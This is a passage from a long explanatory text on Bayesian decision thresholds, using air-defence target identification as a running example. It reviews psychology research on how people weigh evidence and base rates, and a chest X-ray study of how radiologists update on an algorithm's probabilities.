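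If 99% of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the likelihood ratio needed to declare one hostile rises to about 890. The most incriminating set of reports that Ralston's four sensors can give has a ratio of 270, so the system never declares an aircraft hostile. Ralston considers "never engage" the appropriate rule for those sensors and costs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

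Many sensors measure how strong the evidence is, and someone has to choose how strong it must be before the sensor reports "yes". In signal detection theory, this threshold is called the criterion, and it is separate from the sensor's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell the two groups apart.

Suppose the emissions receiver gives every aircraft a match score. The scores of hostile aircraft and of the others follow two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the hostile ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a 2025 paper on human perception, gives the usual way to calculate it:

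d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The receiver has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so d′ = 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. An engineer can move the criterion without touching the receiver:

| Criterion | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| Original | 50% | 50% | 5% |
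| Strict | 20% | 80% | 0.6% |

All three rows have the same d′, so a more lenient criterion catches more hostile aircraft but also produces more false alarms. Operators who get many false alarms may stop responding to alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better sensor. If d′ rose to 2.64, the receiver could catch 84% of hostile aircraft with the original 5% false-alarm rate.

Adding sensors can have the same effect. Ralston's four sensors can produce 54 combinations of reports, which he ranks by likelihood ratio. Declaring "hostile" for every combination above a cut-off catches as many hostile aircraft as possible for the resulting false-alarm rate. A cut-off that catches half the hostile aircraft also misidentifies about 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. Adding three mediocre sensors reduces that to about 0.2%, provided their errors are independent of the other sensors'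 errors.

No realistic sensor removes the trade-off. In a report on screening airline passengers and compiling watch lists, CREATE (2022) points out that the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold.

The best criterion follows from the decision threshold. Acting is worthwhile when the posterior odds exceed C_FA/C_miss, and the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With a base rate b, the sensor should therefore report "yes" when

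likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss

For bell curves of equal width, the criterion should lie above the midpoint between the two averages by the logarithm of this number divided by d′. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses the same formula to judge how close the animals came to the best criterion. If the receiver had to decide alone, and a false alarm were 4 times as bad as a miss, the best settings would be:

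| Base rate of hostile aircraft | Likelihood ratio needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 49% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 36 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 196 | 0.9% | 0.003% |

If the prior probability that an aircraft is hostile is 1 in 50, a receiver match alone should almost never be enough to classify it as hostile. The receiver is more useful alongside the other sources. If the signals are independent, the unanswered query and the flight profile raise the probability to 44%, and a receiver match then needs a likelihood ratio of only 5.2 to justify firing.

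The base rate changes the criterion for the raw score, but the threshold for the posterior stays at 80% because the posterior already includes the base rate. An operator who demands more than 80% because hostile aircraft are rare is counting their rarity twice.

### When to wait for more evidence

The operator can also wait and collect more evidence. The value of information is how much it is expected to reduce the loss from the final decision.

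Take the 61% case, with a false alarm 4 times as bad as a miss. Without more evidence the operator holds fire, at an expected loss of 0.61 misses. Now suppose a second radar can establish whether the track is sound. From the earlier network, there is a 55% chance that it is, which would raise the probability of "hostile" to 98%, and the operator would fire. There is a 45% chance that the track is wrong, which would lower the probability to 16%, and the operator would hold fire. The expected loss becomes

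0.55 × 0.02 × 4 + 0.45 × 0.16 ≈ 0.12

The check is therefore worth about 0.49 misses, and the operator should request it if it costs less than that.

Evidence is useful only if it can change the decision. On its own, the unanswered query could not affect whether to fire, because 16% is far below the 80% threshold. It is useful here because, together with the other two signals, it can raise the probability above 80%. Someone who assessed each sensor separately might miss this and switch off all three.

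In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this reasoning into a rule for doctors based on two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between.

For the aircraft, the "test" could be sending a fighter that always identifies the aircraft correctly, with a loss equal to 0.1 misses. Ignoring the aircraft has an expected loss of p, so sending the fighter is better than ignoring it if p is above 10%. Firing has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), so sending the fighter is better than firing if p is below 97.5%. The operator should send the fighter at both 16% and 89%, although 89% is above the threshold for firing when no fighter is available. As the loss from sending the fighter increases, the two thresholds move closer together.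 They meet at 80% when that loss is 0.8 misses, and if it is any higher, sending the fighter is never worthwhile.

Delay also adds risk, because a hostile aircraft may attack before the fighter arrives. If half of hostile aircraft would do so, inspection has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5p and is the best choice over a narrower range, from 20% to 87%. At 89%, the operator should now fire at once. At 16%, sending the fighter is no longer worthwhile, because it would arrive too late for half of the hostile aircraft.

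### Wald's sequential test

Evidence often arrives in a series, and the operator must decide after each report whether to wait for another. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a method for this, in which the computer adds up the log-likelihood ratios and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower boundary. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the boundaries are approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). Adding the prior log-odds to the total and to both boundaries expresses the same test in posterior log-odds.

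Suppose the aircraft has not answered the query, so its log-odds of being hostile are −1.64. An imaging radar then takes repeated, conditionally independent looks at it. Each look reports "enemy type" for 80% of hostile aircraft and 20% of the others, so an "enemy type" report adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds and any other result subtracts 1.39. The operator will treat the aircraft as hostile if the probability reaches 95% (log-odds of 2.94) and dismiss it if the probability falls to 1% (−4.60).

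| Look | Report | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −1.64 | 16% | Continue |
| 1 | Yes | −0.25 | 44% | Continue |
| 2 | No | −1.64 | 16% | Continue |
| 3 | Yes | −0.25 | 44% | Continue |
| 4 | Yes | 1.13 | 76% | Continue |
| 5 | Yes | 2.52 | 93% | Continue |
| 6 | Yes | 3.91 | 98% | Hostile |

With these boundaries, the test misses 1.6% of hostile aircraft and wrongly declares 0.4% of other aircraft hostile. It takes an average of 6.5 looks for a hostile aircraft and 5 for any other. A test with a fixed number of looks would need 14 to make errors this rarely. This reduction agrees with the usual factor of two to three given in TU Berlin's interactive demonstration, *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

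This proof covers the number of observations, which is a good measure of the harm from waiting only if every look adds the same harm. An approaching aircraft makes each further delay more dangerous, so the boundaries should move closer together as it gets nearer. They meet at the ordinary threshold at the last moment when firing is still possible. If that moment came after the fifth look, and a false alarm were 4 times as bad as a miss, the operator should fire at 93% rather than wait for 95%.

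The looks also have to be conditionally independent, or one repeated misreading could carry the total across the upper boundary.

### Who sets the costs

Ralston describes the costs as "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities". They depend on the weapons a hostile aircraft might carry, how vulnerable its likely targets are, and the military and political consequences of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Better sensors cannot determine these costs. Durrant-Whyte adds that there is no generally agreed way to combine different people's scales of value into one, so a commander usually has to choose.

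Staff often choose the losses well before an aircraft appears. Stroscher and Schneider's prototype uses loss tables prepared in advance for each combination of circumstances. Bodenmüller's system switches tables when the alert state changes from peace to tension, or when an aircraft enters a self-defence zone. The recommendation can therefore change from "suspect" to "hostile" without any new evidence about the aircraft's identity. An operator who doesn't know about the switch may think the change came from new sensor data.

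Any threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, even if nobody wrote it down. A threshold t is right only if that ratio is t/(1 − t), so a program that uses 50% by default treats the two errors as equally bad. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, says that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio behind their choices, or unaware of it. That makes it hard to tell whether patients would agree with the ratio.

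Suppose a designer thinks a false alarm is 4 times as bad as a miss and makes the console display "hostile" above 80%. The operator thinks it is 20 times as bad and would act only above 95%. Of 100 aircraft that the console labels "hostile", say that 50 have a probability of 85% and 50 have a probability of 99%. Counting a miss as 1 and a false alarm as 20, the operator's expected losses are:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Loss |
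|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on all 100 | 8 | 0 | 160 |
| Fire on none | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Fire only on those at 99% | 0.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

If the console shows only the label, the operator cannot tell the two groups apart and does best to ignore the label every time, even though half of the labelled aircraft are almost certainly hostile. If the console also shows the probability, the operator can use the third policy. When an operator fears misses more than the designer does, the aircraft that worry them may never get a label.

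The operator may also wrongly take "hostile" to mean "more likely than not" and demand further proof out of caution, although the designer has already allowed for the greater harm of a false alarm.

The commander should set the threshold for acting, even when operators can see the probability. If each operator chose their own threshold, two crews could treat the same aircraft differently, and the commander who answers for the result would not have chosen either policy. A console that shows both the probability and the commander's threshold lets operators see which of the two they disagree with. An operator who knows that a damaged friendly aircraft is on its way home has a reason to change the probability, while one who thinks the commander is too willing to risk shooting down a friendly aircraft disagrees with the threshold.

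## How people weigh evidence without an algorithm

An operator who knows that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning should lower the probability that the contact is hostile, but has to judge by how much without a computer's help. Psychologists have compared such judgements with Bayes' rule since the 1960s. People come close to the rule when they combine information from sight and touch, but the probabilities they state are usually far from what it gives.

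### Sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or doing both. A screen and a mirror supplied the image, and two motorised devices pushed back against the fingers as a real bar would. The experimenters could therefore make the bar look one height and feel another, and could add random noise to make the image less reliable.

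They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. This threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of a person's estimates, so it gives the precision of each sense. The formula for averaging two radar ranges by their precision then predicts how people should combine the senses. With the average thresholds, it gives:

| | Threshold, sight alone | Threshold, touch alone | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted threshold, both |
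|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 82% | 2.0 mm |
| Noisiest image | 11 mm | 4.7 mm | 15% | 4.3 mm |

To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks used bars whose visual and felt heights differed, such as one that looked 58 mm tall but felt 52 mm tall. Participants compared these with ordinary bars, whose two heights agreed. The example bar should seem as tall as an ordinary 56.9 mm bar when the image is clear, and as tall as a 52.9 mm bar when the image is noisiest. The measured weights and thresholds were both close to the predictions. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each bar was present. They got no feedback, and none noticed that the two heights sometimes differed.

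The brain may not need to calculate any variances to do this. Ernst and Banks suggest that some neurons respond most strongly to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of response, the product peaks nearer to the peak of the sharper pattern, as the product of two likelihood curves does.

The result has a narrow scope. The two heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks think people might discount one sense if the difference were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the nearly optimal results came from experiments in which the seen and felt objects were in the same place. The formula also treats all heights as equally likely beforehand, so the experiment did not test whether people use a base rate correctly.

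### Too little updating

The psychologist Ward Edwards used a simple problem to show how people fall short when they have to state a probability. One urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, 8 red and 4 blue. How probable is it that the chips came from the mostly red urn?

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, or 97%. Edwards reported that most people intuitively answer 70% or 80% (cited in Benjamin, 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*). Edwards's numbers are an illustration, but dozens of experiments with real draws have found the same error, which psychologists call conservatism.

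Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found one reason for it in a similar problem with two decks of cards. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards carried one mark and one-third another, and in deck B the proportions were the other way round. They gave different groups samples of different sizes, all with two-thirds of the cards showing deck A's more common mark:

| Cards drawn | Correct probability of deck A | Median answer |
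|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

The answers stayed close to the proportion in the sample, although how strong the evidence is depends on the difference between the two counts. People don't usually ignore sample size so completely. In the data that Benjamin pooled from 16 papers, the proportion and the sample size both affected people's answers, but the proportion had about twice as strong an effect. Bayes' rule gives them equal weight on the scale he used.

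People may combine evidence by averaging it. Averaging is the right way to combine two estimates of the same height, and the brain seems to do it well. But when independent evidence bears on a yes-or-no question, averaging, like the pooling rules, never gives an answer more extreme than the strongest report, even when the combined evidence justifies one.

People can also update too much when each piece of evidence is weak. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, participants estimated the probability that one of two hypotheses was true after seeing how often an outcome occurred. In the strongest sample, it occurred 10 times in 12. When the outcome's rate was 60% under the first hypothesis and 25% under the second, the median estimate for the first was 90%, but the correct probability was 99.9%. When the rates were 60% and 50%, the median estimate was 85%, but the correct probability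 was 80%. An operator might therefore underrate a good sensor and overrate a poor one.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for conservatism. People may misjudge how probable each sample is under each hypothesis, they may judge this correctly but give it too little weight when they update, or they may avoid stating extreme probabilities. Edwards later designed computer programs that took people's priors and likelihoods and multiplied them. Such a program corrects the second problem, but if people misjudge the likelihoods, it will combine the wrong numbers.

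### Too little use of the base rate

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem about base rates, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time.

The witness's statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the prior odds of Green are 15 to 85. The posterior odds of Green are therefore 60 to 85, a probability of 41%, so the cab was probably Blue. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, 36% answered 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Only about 10% came close to the right answer.

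People understand base rates when they have no other information. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that 70% of a set of people were engineers and the rest lawyers, and told another group that 30% were engineers. When asked how likely it was that someone picked at random was an engineer, participants gave the base rate. But the median estimate for a man called Dick, whose short description contained nothing about his profession, was 50% in both groups. Later experiments with uninformative descriptions gave mixed results, but it is well established that people give base rates too little weight after reading an informative description. They usually don't ignore them completely.

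Bar-Hillel argued that people use a base rate when it seems relevant to the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky found that people neglected the base rate far less when told that 85% of the city's cab accidents involved Blue cabs, rather than that 85% of its cabs were Blue. The arithmetic is the same, but the accident figure seems relevant to how Blue cabs are driven. An operator may likewise find "1 in 50 contacts is hostile" easier to disregard than "1 in 50 contacts on this route at this hour is hostile".

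Benjamin lists doctors' diagnoses among the settings outside the laboratory where researchers have discussed base-rate neglect. In the surveys described in the section on calibration, physicians greatly overestimated the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. This looks like an example, although physicians also overestimated the probability before the test.

If the family physicians' estimate before the test is comparable with the attending physicians' estimate after it, the mammogram raised the estimate from 10% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct figures, from 0.2% to between 3% and 9%, imply a ratio of roughly 15 to 50. By this calculation, the physicians did not give the mammogram too much weight, and may have given it too little. They started from a base rate about 50 times too high, an error that teaching them Bayes' rule would not have corrected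 but telling them the base rate might have.

### Grether's model

It may seem odd that people underreact to evidence in the chip problem and overreact to it in the cab problem. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that allows for both. It gives the evidence and the prior a weight each:

posterior log-odds = b × log-likelihood ratio + d × prior log-odds

Bayes' rule is the case b = d = 1. The unanswered query, with its likelihood ratio of 9.5 and base rate of 2%, shows what other weights do:

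| b | d | What the person does | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Follows Bayes' rule | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Gives the evidence too little weight | 6% |
| 1.5 | 1 | Gives the evidence too much weight | 37% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Gives the base rate too little weight | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | Ignores the base rate | 90% |
| 1 | 1.5 | Gives the base rate too much weight | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Gives both too little weight | 31% |

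In the chip problem the two urns are equally probable at first, so the prior log-odds are zero and d has no effect. An answer of 75% then means that b is about 0.3. In the cab problem the base rate favours Blue and the witness's report favours Green, so a low d moves the answer towards Green. The answer of 80% fits b = 1 and d = 0, although one answer cannot identify both weights. A person with b and d both below 1 can therefore make both errors. The last row of the table shows someone who gives the base rate and the evidence the correct relative weights but still gives a probability almost twice the correct one.

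Benjamin reviewed the experiments and calculated average weights (he calls the first one c rather than b):

| Type of experiment | b | d |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All evidence at once, participants paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| A single draw | 0.70 | – |
| Evidence one piece at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The averages are all below 1, but they depend heavily on the problem. The weight on evidence falls as samples get larger and as each draw becomes more informative, which is why it is so much higher for a single draw. In studies that presented evidence one piece at a time, estimates of b ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 and estimates of d from 0.51 to 1.88. Benjamin treats the two numbers as descriptions of people's errors, not as fixed traits.

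They also hide differences between people. In several of the studies, a third to a half of participants did not change their estimate after a new signal. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) notes that people may underweight the prior, the likelihood or both.

Suppose an operator receives the three signals about the aircraft one at a time and has the average weights from the last row, 0.53 and 0.88. After each signal, the operator's new estimate becomes the prior for the next one:

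| | Bayes' rule | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 2% |
| No answer to the query | 16% | 10% |
| Flight profile | 44% | 23% |
| Radio emissions | 89% | 53% |

With the weights from the other kinds of experiment (0.70 for a single draw and 0.60 for the prior), the estimate after the unanswered query would be 32%, which is too high instead of too low. A designer therefore cannot predict from the laboratory averages whether a particular operator will estimate too high or too low, and would need a record of that operator's own estimates to do so.

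When evidence arrives in a series, a d below 1 also makes recent signals count for more than old ones, because each update discounts the person's prior belief, including the evidence already built into it. Even a signal that supports a belief can weaken it. Griffin and Tversky gave participants a prior of 90% for a hypothesis and then a sample of 10 draws, in which 6 supported it and 4 did not. The correct answer was 95%, but the median answer was 70%. In another experiment, the experimenter drew a "sample" of no beads and asked people to update their estimate of the probability of one of two boxes. Their average estimate fell from 69.9% to 66.9%.

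Training helps somewhat. In one study, people who learned the correct answer after each of 60 chip problems stopped updating too little, mostly within the first 10 problems. When they moved on to a problem that untrained people tend to get right, they updated too much. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence. Base-rate neglect also shrinks with practice and feedback but persists after extensive training.

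Grether's model is still used. For instance, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) fits a version of it to beliefs that people revised after receiving advice from an AI system.

### Counting shared evidence twice

Grether's model takes the likelihood ratio of the whole body of evidence as given. If two signals share an error, a person also has to notice the overlap, and many people don't. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* with participants who knew exactly how the signals overlapped.

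The participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers. A second group saw A's estimate of 12, followed by the averages of A and B (10.5), A and C (11), and A and D (6).

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others. The best answer for both was the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the second group's four numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

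The same happened in nine of the ten tasks. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), Enke and Zimmermann report a median in the main experiment of 0.68 for people who saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 for those who did not. Most people either worked out the original estimates or took the overlapping numbers almost at face value.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the error. Participants could not start until they had correctly calculated some of these averages themselves. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payment for accuracy, people spent longer on the tasks but made the same error. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either:

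- With only two computers and one average, the error disappeared. This is weak evidence on its own, because the average was already the right answer and people could copy it.
- With two computers but more messages, it came back, although the required arithmetic was no harder.
- When people switched between overlapping and independent numbers from task to task, it shrank considerably, because the contrast drew their attention to the overlap.

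A hint to think carefully about where the numbers came from worked about as well as the switching. People could handle the overlap once they noticed it, so a console that showed which signals depend on the same radar track might prevent much of the error. But the overlap in the experiment was very simple. Working out how a tracker error affects two likelihood ratios is much harder than undoing an average, and an operator who notices the problem may still not know how much to correct.

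Experience may not teach people to look for the overlap. In the example above, the true number was 10, so the people who counted A's estimate too heavily happened to come closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Enke and Zimmermann also ran trading experiments in which participants were told the truth and their losses after every round, but found little sign of learning.

Counting evidence twice can make people overconfident even if they update too little on each report, but the two errors can also cancel out. The operator with average weights treated the three signals as independent and reached 53%, not far from the correct answer of 61%, which takes the tracker error into account. If training removed only the double counting, this operator would give the emissions match its proper ratio of 2 instead of 10 and end at 33%, further from the correct answer.

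### Natural frequencies

Critics of this research, most prominently the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, object that problems stated in percentages make people look worse at reasoning than they are. They argue that people experience cases one at a time and can count them, so much of the error disappears when the same problem is stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population.

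Among 100 cabs, 15 would be Green and 85 Blue. The witness would call 12 of the Green cabs and 17 of the Blue ones "Green", so 12 of the 29 cabs he calls "Green", or 41%, really are. The reader no longer has to weigh the base rate against the witness, because the counts of 12 and 17 already include it. The table of 1,000 aircraft at the start, with 19 hostile among the 117 that did not answer, works the same way.

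Replacing percentages with whole numbers is not enough. "The witness is right about 80 of every 100 Green cabs and wrong about 20 of every 100 Blue cabs" uses counts, but from two groups made equal in size. This removes the base rate, so the reader has to add it back.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Benjamin cites a 2007 review by Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman, who concluded that frequency formats weaken base-rate neglect but do not eliminate it. The wording of the problems therefore accounts for part of the neglect that Kahneman and Tversky found. Displaying counts is an easy improvement, but the operator's answer still needs to be checked.

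Someone also has to supply the counts. A physician who believes that 10% of the women she screens have breast cancer will fill in the table with 100 cases per 1,000 instead of 2, and will get the wrong answer even though her reasoning from there is correct. An operator who knows that a damaged aircraft is on its way home may have no comparable cases to count.

Counts can correct for overlapping signals only if someone has counted the signals together. Separate tables for the query, the flight profile and the emissions could each be accurate, but an operator who combined them as independent evidence would again get 89% instead of 61%.

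## How people update on an algorithm's estimate

An algorithm can count past cases, combine the signals and show the operator a single probability. But the operator also has their own estimate, often based on some of the same data, and has to decide how much to change it in response to the algorithm's. Radiologists face this task when software gives its own reading of an X-ray they are examining.

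### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Participants saw each X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an algorithm's probabilities, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can help explain what the image shows. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung often comes from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

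The algorithm was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists knew that it used only the image. Before they started, they read about its past performance and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the algorithm's predictions and then with them. The last two groups show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient differs with and without the algorithm.

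Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mainly order the tests that do exist for patients they already suspect have the condition. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai hospital in New York to read all the X-rays with the clinical histories. A condition counted as present if the average of the panel's probability estimates was above 50%, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

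### A better algorithm but no average gain

The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The algorithm was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it. Given a random patient from each group, it would assign the higher probability to the one with the condition 85% of the time. Statistically combining its predictions with a radiologist's would raise this to 88%, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the algorithm's did not.

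Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, counting "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. The two kinds of extra information changed it as follows:

| | Change in average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's probabilities | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Clinical history | −0.009 | 0.004 |

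The history reduced the error by 4%, while the algorithm's probabilities made no detectable difference. When radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions, they did move their own estimates about 18% closer to the algorithm's, and they took about 4% longer. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the results.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The radiologists became more accurate when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the scale. Their accuracy also rose when they had been unsure before seeing the prediction, and fell when they had already been confident that the condition was absent. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm than without it.

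The losses need careful interpretation because this measure of error is not a proper scoring rule. If a patient's true probability is 20% and a radiologist raises an estimate from 5% to 20%, the expected error rises from 0.23 to 0.32, so a correct move towards the middle can look like a loss. But the radiologists' treatment recommendations also agreed with the panel less often when the algorithm was uncertain, and that result does not depend on how far their probabilities were from 0 or 1.

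### The weights on the algorithm and on oneself

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's model, which weights new evidence by b and the prior by d. Here the prior is the radiologist's estimate without the algorithm, and the new evidence is the algorithm's prediction.

A radiologist can judge the strength of that evidence by how much the prediction would mean to someone who had not seen the X-ray, or by how much it adds to what the radiologist has already seen. Bayes' rule requires the second. The difference matters because the radiologists' estimates and the algorithm's predictions are not conditionally independent. Even among patients with the same verdict from the panel, the radiologists' unaided estimates were higher when the algorithm's predictions were higher.

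In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignore the overlap and give a weight of b = 0.26 to the algorithm's estimate and d = 0.88 to their own. Agarwal and colleagues call the lower weight on the algorithm "automation neglect" and the failure to allow for the overlap "signal dependence neglect".

Suppose a radiologist puts a condition at 30%, and the algorithm's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 by itself but only 3 once the overlap is counted. The correct posterior odds are

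(0.30/0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29

which is a probability of 56%. The fitted model instead predicts log-odds of

0.26 × ln 9 + 0.88 × ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.17

which is 46%. With a weight of 0.26, a ratio of 9 has the effect of a ratio of only 1.8. The two errors partly cancel out, as the result for each one alone shows:

| | Ratio used | Weights (b, d) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 3 | 1, 1 | 56% |
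| Ignores the overlap only | 9 | 1, 1 | 79% |
| Uses the wrong weights only | 3 | 0.26, 0.88 | 39% |
| Makes both errors | 9 | 0.26, 0.88 | 46% |

As with the operator who double-counted the tracker error, correcting only the neglect of overlap would make this estimate worse.

### Updating in the wrong direction

Giving the algorithm too little weight cannot by itself explain why the radiologists sometimes did worse with it. Someone who makes only this error moves towards the correct probability and stops short of it. If they cross the threshold for treating a patient, the correct probability is past it too, so any change in their decision is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1, which is close to the fitted 0.88.

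Ignoring the overlap can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients and a calibrated algorithm gives one of them 30%. To someone who has not seen the X-ray, this is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of

(0.30/0.70) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 2.4

A radiologist has already looked at the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%. The algorithm predicts 30%, which is mildly reassuring if it usually gives a higher probability to X-rays that look this suspicious. With a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the radiologist's estimate should fall to 41%. A radiologist who applies the fitted weights and ignores the overlap between the algorithm's evidence and their own raises it to 56%.

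The data show this pattern. When the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what ignoring the overlap would do to a person's update:

| Update if the person ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Actual change in error | Change under Bayes' rule |
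|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists improved only in the first group. The last column averages about −0.08 when weighted by each group's share of cases, so ideal use of the algorithm would have removed roughly a third of the error. Some of that gain probably comes from correcting the radiologists' own calibration, which would help even without an algorithm.

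An operator who watches the same radar track that feeds the console's algorithm can make the same mistake. The operator has already taken the suspicious flight profile into account, and a moderately high estimate on the console may be lower than the profile alone would justify.

### Deciding who should read each case

If radiologists often do worse when they see the algorithm's prediction, a hospital may do better to hide it from them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide cases among the algorithm alone, radiologists who do not see its prediction, and radiologists who do. The hospital would look at the prediction first and use it to assign each case.

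The calculation depends on the cost of a radiologist's time, which the researchers set at $10 per patient, and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad, which implies a probability threshold of about 33% for recommending follow-up.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of the cases, usually without seeing the algorithm's prediction, and the algorithm should decide the rest alone. When the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions helped the radiologists, but it was more accurate alone than they were with its help.

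Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the policy with the lowest loss from errors also saves $4.90 of their time per patient.

If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, they would always do at least as well with the algorithm's prediction as without it, so there would be no reason to hide it from them. Even at a cost of $10,000 per miss, the algorithm would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's reading would not change the decision in those cases.

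No hospital has trialled the policy. The calculation deals with one condition at a time, but an X-ray may show several. Few patients had predictions above 80%. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently under the policy. If they know they only receive the cases that were difficult for the algorithm, they know something about its prediction without seeing it.

### How far the radiology results can be trusted

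The experiment is older than the 2026 paper. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reported its main findings under the same title. With a newer algorithm, the share of cases that radiologists should read could be quite different. How people combine its predictions with their own may change less, but a study of one algorithm cannot show that.

The expert panel matters more than it may seem. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with standards built from the average readings of the other participants, either with or without the clinical history:

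| Standard | Radiologists the algorithm beats | Effect of the algorithm on error | Effect of the history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five experts | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Participants who did not | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

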